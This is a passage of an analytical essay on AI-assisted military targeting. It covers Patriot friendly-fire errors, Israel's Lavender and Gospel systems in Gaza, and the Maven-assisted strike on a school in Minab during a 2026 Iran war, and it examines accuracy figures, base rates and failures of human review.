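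The targets were also easier. Iraq fired slower missiles that, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight, though the Board thought their short range still made them somewhat demanding. Samson pointed out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. Nine out of nine is also a small sample, so the true success rate could be as low as 72 percent at 95 percent confidence.

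Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names one of the dead as Lt. Nathan White of Texas. The software had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* recounts a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the system's radar.

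The Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it found three general weaknesses. First, the encrypted Identification Friend or Foe system, Mode IV, "performed very poorly". Second, Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and crews were trained to trust its software, so their automation bias was partly a result of training.

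The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to support it. Control alone would not have been enough, because an isolated crew with a false label on its screen and no answer from the aircraft has little to check the label against. The officers of the Vincennes had full control when they fired. Better identification and shared tracks would give operators a basis for overruling the system.

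### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or about 4,556 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. The Board rounds this ratio to 4,000 to one.

Suppose that Patriot recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a threat. It is then right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights. But it raises 41 false alarms and only nine true ones, so the share of alarms that are false is

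41 ÷ (41 + 9) = 82 percent

A crew that trusted every alarm would fire at friendly aircraft more than four times as often as at missiles.

| Friendly flights mistaken for threats | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31 percent |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4 percent |

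The third row matches the two aircraft that Patriot shot down. The system avoided that mistake on 99.995 percent of flights, but two of the 11 engagements the Board describes were against friendly aircraft. The per-flight figure is rough, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. With about 60 batteries in the field, the Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per sighting may have been far lower.

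The same software would look much better in the war the Army designed it for. If 900 missiles had arrived among the same 41,000 flights, an error rate of one in 1,000 would still have produced 41 false alarms, but these would have been only 4 percent of all alarms. Automatic fire makes sense under such an attack, because a crew that stopped to check every track would let missiles through. In 2003 real missiles were rare, so checking would have carried less risk and prevented more mistaken shots. The number of people wrongly identified in Gaza also depends on how many harmless people the software screens.

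### What the tests had sampled

According to the Army, the version of Patriot designed to stop ballistic missiles had passed all its engineering tests against missile targets before the 1991 war. Bush told the Raytheon workers that critics had been wrong to doubt whether test-range results would hold up in battle. But the designers had prepared Patriot for Soviet missiles flying at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. Iraq's lengthened Scuds flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second and usually broke apart on the way down, so Patriot had to pick out a warhead from a stream of debris. The Army and Raytheon adapted the software to the higher speed in less than a week, which left little time for testing.

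Those test results influenced how the Army interpreted Patriot's combat record. Hildreth found that the Army had relied partly on them in assuming that Patriot could be expected to destroy Scuds. The Army should instead have used the combat record to check the test results. Patriot did not undergo an endurance test until after Dhahran.

A test would have had little chance of directly catching the 2003 error of firing on friendly aircraft. If Patriot shoots at one friendly flight in 20,500, testers would need about 61,000 friendly flights, more than the coalition flew in the war, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Only simulation could supply that many. Mode IV failures were far more common, and the Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had already revealed them. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix them.

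## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza: target counts and a 90 percent accuracy figure

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used software in Gaza to tell members of armed groups from everyone else. The war there began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 251. Israel's response has killed more than 73,000 people, according to Gaza Health Ministry figures reported by PBS.

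The Israeli army's Gospel system, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites to attack. Its Lavender system reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said an internal check had found Lavender 90 percent accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge such reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

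### Suggestions and scores

Israel's military, the IDF, and its critics agree on much of what the Gospel does. In a June 2024 statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says the tool combines separate sets of data and points an analyst towards objects that may have a military use. The analyst must examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target. Approved sites go into a "target bank", according to The Jerusalem Post. The army and its critics disagree over how thoroughly analysts check the suggestions. +972 Magazine's sources said that the Gospel generated targets almost automatically, and one former officer, in an extract published by Longreads (2023), called the result a "mass assassination factory".

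Accounts of Lavender differ much more. +972 Magazine's sources said it gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they are a militant. It learns from the records of known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looks for similar features in other people. A book by a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind. The book's examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

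*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with a legal researcher and a computer scientist, identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software learns from a small group of confirmed militants and a very large group of people whose status is unknown. Neither group provides confirmed civilians, so the developers cannot simply count how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant, and someone has to check a sample by hand. The software's scores produce targets only after the army sets a threshold.

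In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database". This is hard to accept given a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the colonel heading Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He did not name Lavender and may have meant another tool, but the army had evidently used software of this kind by 2021. In its October 2026 statement, the army neither mentioned nor denied a score.

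In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed one of the officers' claims, that officers could kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

| Point | Israeli military | +972 Magazine's sources | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | A system that scores almost everyone in Gaza | The 2023 lecture on a similar system |
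| Human check | An analyst's independent examination | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | No public audit |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Assessed strike by strike | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant | The New York Times, on the limit of 20 |
| Accuracy | No published figure | 90 percent | No public test |

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new machine produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. At face value, that is a 730-fold increase in the rate. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, repeats the figures as a comparison between the Gospel and human analysts.

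Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year must describe a quiet period, because people could evidently work much faster in wartime. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets in Gaza by 10 November 2023, which Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, describes as more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. That suggests several thousand targets in 2014, and at 50 a year analysts would have needed about a century to find 5,000. The army had also set up a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build up a bank of targets in advance, according to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, so the comparison mixes the effect of software with that of new staff.

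The machine's reported rate of 100 targets a day was also too low to explain the bombing in 2023. At that rate, it would have supplied 3,500 targets in those 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. The others must have come from the existing target bank, faster production or other sources, possibly including Lavender.

The number of targets is a measure of performance and does not show whether Hamas lost its ability to fight. The military argument for a long list is still serious. The army estimated that Hamas had tens of thousands of militants, many of them hidden among civilians, and it had not routinely tracked the junior ones before the war. Finding them quickly could have weakened the force that Israeli ground troops were about to fight.

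The officers' accounts suggest that each extra target was worth less than the one before. One of them called the junior militants "garbage targets". Another, E., said the army stopped bombing them en masse after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The supply of bombs had become the limit, so a longer target list would not have allowed more strikes.

The number of targets struck also became a goal in itself. According to a Yedioth Ahronoth account cited by Ben Daniel, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked two days into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that superiors shouted at his staff for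 more targets. He said that on days when they ran out, they attacked people with lower scores.

### How the army arrived at 90 percent

According to +972 Magazine's sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence for each name.

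The test behind the 90 percent figure was in some ways better than those behind most headline comparisons, because the army drew the sample at random from the software's real output, during the war in which it planned to use the software. But the checkers worked for an organisation that was short of targets, and the army has published neither the data nor the figure.

The 90 percent is a figure for precision, not recall, so it gives no information about how many militants Lavender missed. At its peak, B. said, the system marked 37,000 people. If the rate held for all of them, the number wrongly marked was

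0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

That is fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, but a tiny error rate in a large population still produces many mistakes, as with the friendly flights that Patriot screened.

+972 Magazine gives the sample size only as "several hundred". For a sample of 300, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points either way. The number of people wrongly marked would then be somewhere between about 2,400 and 5,000.

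That margin covers only sampling error, and changes to the threshold may have mattered more. B. said that the number of people marked changed all the time, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. In an invented example, 27,000 people are above the original threshold and 90 percent of them are correctly marked. Lowering the threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom only 60 percent are militants, because people with lower scores are less likely to be militants if the score is informative. Precision for the whole list falls to 82 percent, and 6,700 people are wrongly marked. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, notes that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

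It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a person "affiliated with Hamas" might be a fighter, a police officer or a clerk. Under the IDF's rules, people are lawful targets only if they belong to an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or take a direct part in the fighting. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on Internal Security Ministry employees in the training. If the checkers were equally loose, and 15 of every 90 people they counted as correct were civilian employees, only 75 percent of those marked would have been lawful targets and 9,250 would not.

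+972 Magazine says the check was for affiliation with Hamas, but later treats the other 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Some later accounts are even less precise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, gives Lavender a "10% identification error margin", as if this were a fixed property of the system.

The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked, and the officers disagree about how long it used the list for mass strikes. E.'s account implies that the bombing of junior militants was ending at about the time the army approved Lavender's lists. Another source said that a few weeks into the war, everyone Lavender had marked went into the systems that tracked people to their homes. The blanket approval may have led to few deaths if E. is right, or thousands if the other source is.

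A classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants killed by May 2025, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Even if all of them had been on Lavender's list, they would make up only 24 percent of the 37,000 people on it. The comparison leaves out people who died after Lavender marked them by mistake, since they would not belong in a database of militants.

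### From a name to a house

Even when Lavender identified the right person, the bomb could hit someone else. The sources said the army usually attacked marked people at home, using other software that tracked phones, including a program called Where's Daddy?, to alert an officer when they arrived. B. said Lavender's most common mistakes occurred when a target had given their phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army bombed that person at home. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that phone-location data was too imprecise to establish who was in a place or how many civilians were nearby.

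Suppose that the name is right 90 percent of the time, that the phone still belongs to that person 90 percent of the time, and that the person is still at home when the bomb falls 85 percent of the time. If these are independent, the chance that a strike finds the militant it was meant for is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69

The second and third rates are invented. The army could have estimated the real ones by sampling 300 completed strikes instead of 300 names and finding out who had died. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) report that in many cases the target was not there. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for the film, which is named after the Hebrew military term for collateral damage.

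Careful review could have caught some of these errors. The IDF says that an analyst must independently examine every target. If analysts did so and removed four out of five wrong names, the 3,700 would fall to 740. But B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women. That check could not identify a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. By B.'s account the procedure required nothing more, so this was not ordinary automation bias.

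Another officer defended the short check by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. But the army could have done a longer check for everyone. At half an hour each, 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 15 days for 100 analysts working 12-hour shifts. The targeting directorate had hundreds of people, although they had other work. The army also needed to check only the people it was about to attack.

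### Who died

The total number of deaths is less disputed than it used to be. Ben Daniel writes that Israeli military officials, who had routinely disputed the Health Ministry's figures, reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* notes suspicions that the ministry had inflated its data for political reasons, but cites recent studies that found no sign of systematic over-reporting. Others think the count is too low because it leaves out people missing under the rubble.

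How many of the dead were civilians is much harder to establish. Middle East Eye's *Israeli military’s own data* sets the 8,900 militants in the classified database against a total of at least 53,000 dead in May 2025:

1 − 8,900 ÷ 53,000 ≈ 0.83

The investigation describes the result as "at least" 83 percent, but that holds only if the database is reasonably complete. The database could have missed militants whom Israel never identified or whose deaths it did not learn about. Israeli officials have generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for each militant killed. Even at two to one, about 17,700 of the dead would have been militants, twice as many as the database listed.

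Population data allow a rough check that doesn't depend on Israeli intelligence. According to *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip*, adult men made up 30 percent of Gaza's population but an estimated 42 percent of those killed by the end of April 2024. If militants were all adult men and everyone else who died was a random resident, militants would have been about 18 percent of the dead. That is close to the database's 17 percent, though the estimate covers an earlier period. The assumption is crude, because civilian men may have run more risks than women by going out for food or to rescue neighbours, which would lower the true share of militants. The share would be higher if bombs fell mostly on homes where women and children were sheltering.

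These figures don't show which deaths resulted from Lavender or the Gospel. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* reports that women and girls were 22 percent of the dead in the 2014 war, 25 percent in 2021, and 43 percent between 7 and 26 October 2023. For most of that last period, the army had reportedly not yet approved Lavender's lists and used the system only as an auxiliary tool. The increase was therefore probably due more to the decision to bomb homes, and to the number of civilian deaths the army allowed, than to Lavender.

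The same figures make it hard to accept the army's claim, reported by the NZ Herald, that these tools had "minimised collateral damage". The army may mean that even more civilians would have died without them, but it has published nothing that would let anyone check this.

### What better software would have changed

An officer called A. gave +972 Magazine the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If everyone inside died, 100 strikes on such targets at 90 percent accuracy would kill 90 militants and 1,010 other people, compared with 100 militants and 1,000 others if every target were correctly identified.

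| Other people in each house | Others killed per militant at 90 percent accuracy | With perfect identification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 20 |

Perfectly accurate software would reduce the number of other people killed per militant by only about a tenth, while choosing houses with half as many people in them would cut it roughly in half. Real strikes often killed fewer people than these figures imply, since not everyone in a house dies and the reported limits were maximums.

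B. said that after the first week the army kept the software but lowered the number of civilians that officers could kill per junior militant from 15 to five. The lower limit made it "really difficult for us to attack", he said, because they could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was in. The army later raised the limit again.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues in the army's defence that commanders estimate civilian deaths in order to limit them, and notes that +972 Magazine's own sources described such a check before strikes. The check exists, but how much it protects civilians depends on how many deaths are allowed. Gen. Peter Gersten said that in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero civilian deaths, and that he needed special permission for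 a strike expected to kill 15. The IDF denies setting limits by category and says that it weighs each strike individually. Ben Kimon (2026) reports for the Israeli news site ynet that the IDF also firmly rejects the documentary's claim that it approved strikes expecting hundreds of deaths.

The software may have contributed more to the number of strikes than to the deaths in each one. In earlier wars, the army individually investigated a few dozen senior commanders before attacking them at home. After 7 October, the sources said, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, and Abraham argues that it could not have marked tens of thousands of people without AI. He is probably right, but it is less clear that the army would have dropped fewer bombs without those names, given what Netanyahu reportedly demanded in the first two days. The tools did make it very easy to add targets.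 One officer said he had put about 1,200 new ones into the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

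## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

American forces also had a long target list when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven. On the first morning, missiles also destroyed a primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

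### What the 1,000 counts

CSIS gives no source for the figure or the comparison, and it does not define "target", which could mean a base, a building or a single aim point. The school shared a walled compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The attack hit at least five buildings there, according to an Associated Press (AP) analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. It could therefore count as one target or as five or more.

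Accounts also differ on what the software contributed. Senior US officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Reports have used the same round number for both the targets that software suggested and the targets that forces struck. Those totals would match only if commanders accepted nearly every suggestion and used no targets from other sources.

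The "tenfold increase" may not come from the war, but from an older estimate of capacity that someone attached to a new count of strikes. CSIS also cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Manson puts Maven's daily capacity at 1,000 targets without language models and 5,000 with them, which matches the fivefold gain. A tenfold gain from computer vision would imply a starting point of about 100 targets a day.

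It looks too generous as a comparison with earlier air campaigns. The coalition flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day over Iraq in 2003. If only one in ten struck a target, the coalition was already hitting more than 100 targets a day without Maven.

Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm, nevertheless found that the strikes hit more sites in the first days of the war than recent American or Israeli campaigns had at their start, including the one in Gaza. The Wall Street Journal reported that the strikes hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to The Decoder.

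Speed on the first day can have military value, because a force that hits radars, missile launchers and headquarters within hours gives the enemy less time to move or use them. Every strike needs a suitable weapon, something to carry it, a route and a time that does not clash with other strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of this planning into minutes, so planners with older tools might well have managed fewer targets. CSIS also writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no test of either.

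### Targets prepared before the war

Some, perhaps most, of the first day's targets were on file long before the war. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Sen. Tim Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" used in the initial strikes. Neither Kaine nor CSIS says how many targets were on those lists. The Minab compound had been in the database for well over ten years, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

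The first-day total therefore mostly measures how fast a force can strike the targets on a list. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but nobody had to check a building in 86 seconds if it had been on the list since the 2010s. If an adequate check took an hour (a made-up figure for illustration), 25 analysts could have checked a thousand targets in one 40-hour week at any time before the war. The United States chose when to start the war, so it controlled how much time its analysts had for these checks.

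Targets found on the day, such as mobile launchers, are different because the staff has to check and strike them before they move, so the pace of strikes does limit the pace of checking. Separate totals for prepared and newly found targets would have made the figure of 1,000 much more informative.

### How a school remained a military target

The school building was once part of the neighbouring Guard base. The New Arab reports that satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but that by 2016 a fence divided it and the school had its own entrance. American military intelligence continued to classify the site as a Guard facility.

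Bloomberg published a detailed account of the failure in September 2026, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal inquiry. According to Kalinin's (2026) summary for the Ukrainian news site Focus, one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The Los Angeles Times had already reported the missed note. According to The Decoder's summary of that earlier report, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

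That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some American target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The imagery was also seven years old at the time of the strike, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. An image from 2019 should have shown the fence, which was visible by 2016. If both reports are right, the planners had an image that contradicted their label, and the failure was that nobody compared it with an older one or asked what the fence was for.

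In July 2026, CNN cited three anonymous sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab, which relays the report, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

Two further checks could have stopped the strike. One is target vetting, an optional procedure that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting. The other is a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg's sources said that CENTCOM's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one and had not checked the Minab site.

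Reports differ on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, states instead that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both this and the stale record could be true. The record would then explain why planners took the building for a military one, but not why they struck it that morning. A tip about a commander would also have been recent intelligence that the planners would have needed to verify separately.

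### The death toll

Teachers heard at about 9:40 that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Many pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit. A Minab resident told AP that by the end of the day doctors at the local hospital had counted at least 108 bodies and warned that the count was probably too low.

The later counts vary, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out:

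| Who counted | Deaths | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, the day after | About 150 | Soon raised to 168 |
| Iranian state media, as cited in March | At least 175 | Many of them children |
| Airwars, from names and family trees | 157 to 168 | 123 children and 34 adults identified |
| UN mission, September | About 156 | 178 in two strikes, less 22 in the other |

Airwars (2026) has the best-documented count because it identified the victims individually. All 123 children were 13 or younger. The adults included 26 staff members and five parents who each lost at least one child. At least 95 other people were injured. The New Arab cites state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, but AP gives 168 as the total death toll, so the higher figure probably counts some adults twice. Iran's government used the deaths in its propaganda, which is a reason to treat its numbers with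 caution, but the independent count is close to the official one.

### An unpublished inquiry and unnamed officials

The US military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. By early July they had finished much of the work, and CENTCOM was reviewing the findings. President Donald Trump said in late June that he had not read the report and added, "I don't think it was us."

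The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in mid-October. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that it planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes the news to Bloomberg and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. By contrast, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details within a month of the American missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

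Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from people who would not give their names:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A fence and separate entrance by 2016 | Satellite images |
| A missed note by an analyst in 2019 | Unnamed officials, in several reports |
| Ignored warnings to re-verify | Three unnamed sources (CNN) |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials (Bloomberg) |
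| CENTCOM's protection team cut from ten to one | Unnamed sources (Bloomberg) |
| An out-of-date no-strike list | Wes Bryant, a named former Pentagon official |

The missed note is the best supported of the anonymous claims because AP, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times all reported it, but the outlets may have spoken to some of the same officials. Those officials may also prefer to blame an old database rather than a commander.

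On 17 September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile aimed at the base. It did not find that the Americans meant to kill children. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) explains that the mission based its war crime finding on recklessness and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

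If CNN's sources are right, they support this finding, because an official who overrides a warning knows there is a risk. If they are wrong and nobody in CENTCOM had any reason to doubt the record, negligence seems a better description. The mission's report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The White House dismissed the Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither reply, as reported, gives another explanation for how the school was hit.

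### Would old data have misled anyone?

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. On this view, any staff using the same database would have made the mistake, whether they worked with Maven or paper maps. Semafor's report partly supports this view, arguing that people who checked the site against old records had few grounds to question its military label unless they compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones.

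This is persuasive about the origin of the error. The wrong label predated Maven's spread through American headquarters, and no algorithm created it. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects also had little to do with the error, because the school was already on file as a military building. Air Force Times mentions the Minab strike shortly after citing Maven's 60 percent accuracy rate, but that rate is for detecting objects such as vehicles in images.

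But "any process" is too strong, because a process that looked at the site afresh could have caught the mistake. The repeated reviews failed probably because they started from the same record. Suppose that three checks each catch 70 percent of wrong labels. If the checks are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 ≈ 0.027

or about one wrong label in 37. If all three reviewers consult the same out-of-date entry, they are likely to miss the same errors, and as many as 30 percent get through. Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. Those extra validations added confidence but very little information.

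### Trust in the software, and speed

Bloomberg reported that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven, which merges data from more than 150 sources, to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. This would be a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong, as many students did in the 1999 flight-simulation experiment.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. The company is probably right that the government is responsible for its own data, but its reply does little to explain how the product affects its users. A screen that combines 150 sources on one map can look complete, and an officer has no easy way to see that the one tool containing the correction was never connected. A test of Maven with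 realistic, partly outdated records could have measured how often users noticed the outdated ones.

The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile. If the platform repeatedly warned that the data was old, staff had no need to take the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was current. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in different software, or reached the people who built the target list but not those who used it on the day of the strike. The remedy depends on which account is right, because designers can add a missing warning, but commanders have to deal with officials who override warnings for convenience.

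The staff had years to correct the wrong label, which weakens speed as an explanation for it, but speed may have affected how many people died. If American forces could have struck only 100 targets on the first day, as the tenfold claim implies, they would have left some 900 for later. Iranian state media announced at 10:15 that morning that schools across the country were closing, so the building would probably have been empty on any later day. This argument assumes that planners would not have put the building among their first 100 targets, and nobody outside the military knows how they ranked it.

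A longer target list also means more records to check before the first strike. If, hypothetically, two in every 1,000 records are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets has an 18 percent chance of hitting at least one wrong building, and a force that strikes 1,000 has an 86 percent chance. The same quality of data becomes more dangerous as the number of strikes increases.

### Commanders and missing staff

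Lawfare argues that the Defense Department had a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and that AI was not the main problem. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

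Hegseth also sharply cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had directed the Pentagon in late 2022 to create and which worked on preventing mistakes of this kind. According to Bryant, a former branch chief there, the cuts stopped the center's work on updating no-strike lists, the registers of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams as a whole were cut by about 90 percent.

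At an hour per target, CENTCOM's original ten specialists could have checked 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks. The one who remained would have needed 25 weeks. In practice the team would have concentrated on targets near homes, schools and clinics, and even one person could have checked the riskiest few dozen once someone had identified them. But the database listed the school as part of a base.

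The cuts cannot fully explain the strike. The analyst's note went missing in 2019, before the Center existed, and Bryant said the no-strike list was widely known to be outdated while he worked there. A full team might have missed the school too. But the cuts removed people whose job was to check whether the records of buildings were still accurate, and who might have used sources outside the target database. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. "Natural" is probably too strong, but the cuts clearly made such a mistake more likely to go unnoticed.

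### A check that software could have made

While others blame AI, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that better-connected systems and more AI would reduce such errors. Software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. It could also compare satellite images from different years. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site, and that experts did not know whether anyone had asked for an image comparison.

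The proposal is attractive because the job is dull and has to cover every target, which suits a machine, and because the clues at Minab were large and had been visible for a decade. If the software flagged 15 percent of 1,000 targets and each review took an hour, CENTCOM's one remaining specialist would need 150 hours, or less than four weeks, to review them. Checking all 1,000 would take 25 weeks. The method would be worth using even if most of the flags were false alarms.

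Public maps contain mistakes, and a government at war could label a base as a school, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the list. The greater difficulty is getting someone to act on the flag. CNN's sources said officials passed over such a warning, and another automated alert would have been just as easy to ignore. The check would work better if the software blocked the release of a flagged target until a named officer had recorded a reason for keeping it.

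The Pentagon later announced an AI agent initiative that The Decoder describes as a step in the direction the experts wanted. When Bloomberg asked about faults in MIDB and its delayed replacement, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both, did not directly address them and pointed to its analysts' thorough work. Linking the analyst's tool to the main database would not have required AI, and agents that search unconnected databases will miss the same information the staff missed.

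In his letter, Kaine asked what formal procedure an analyst has for reporting a doubt about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. He requested answers by 14 August.

### Measuring the whole campaign

Few figures have been published for the campaign as a whole. At a session on 16 March, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Iran reported that the war had killed more than 1,000 civilians (UN Geneva, *HRC 61*, 2026). The Minab school strike would account for up to about 16 percent of those deaths.

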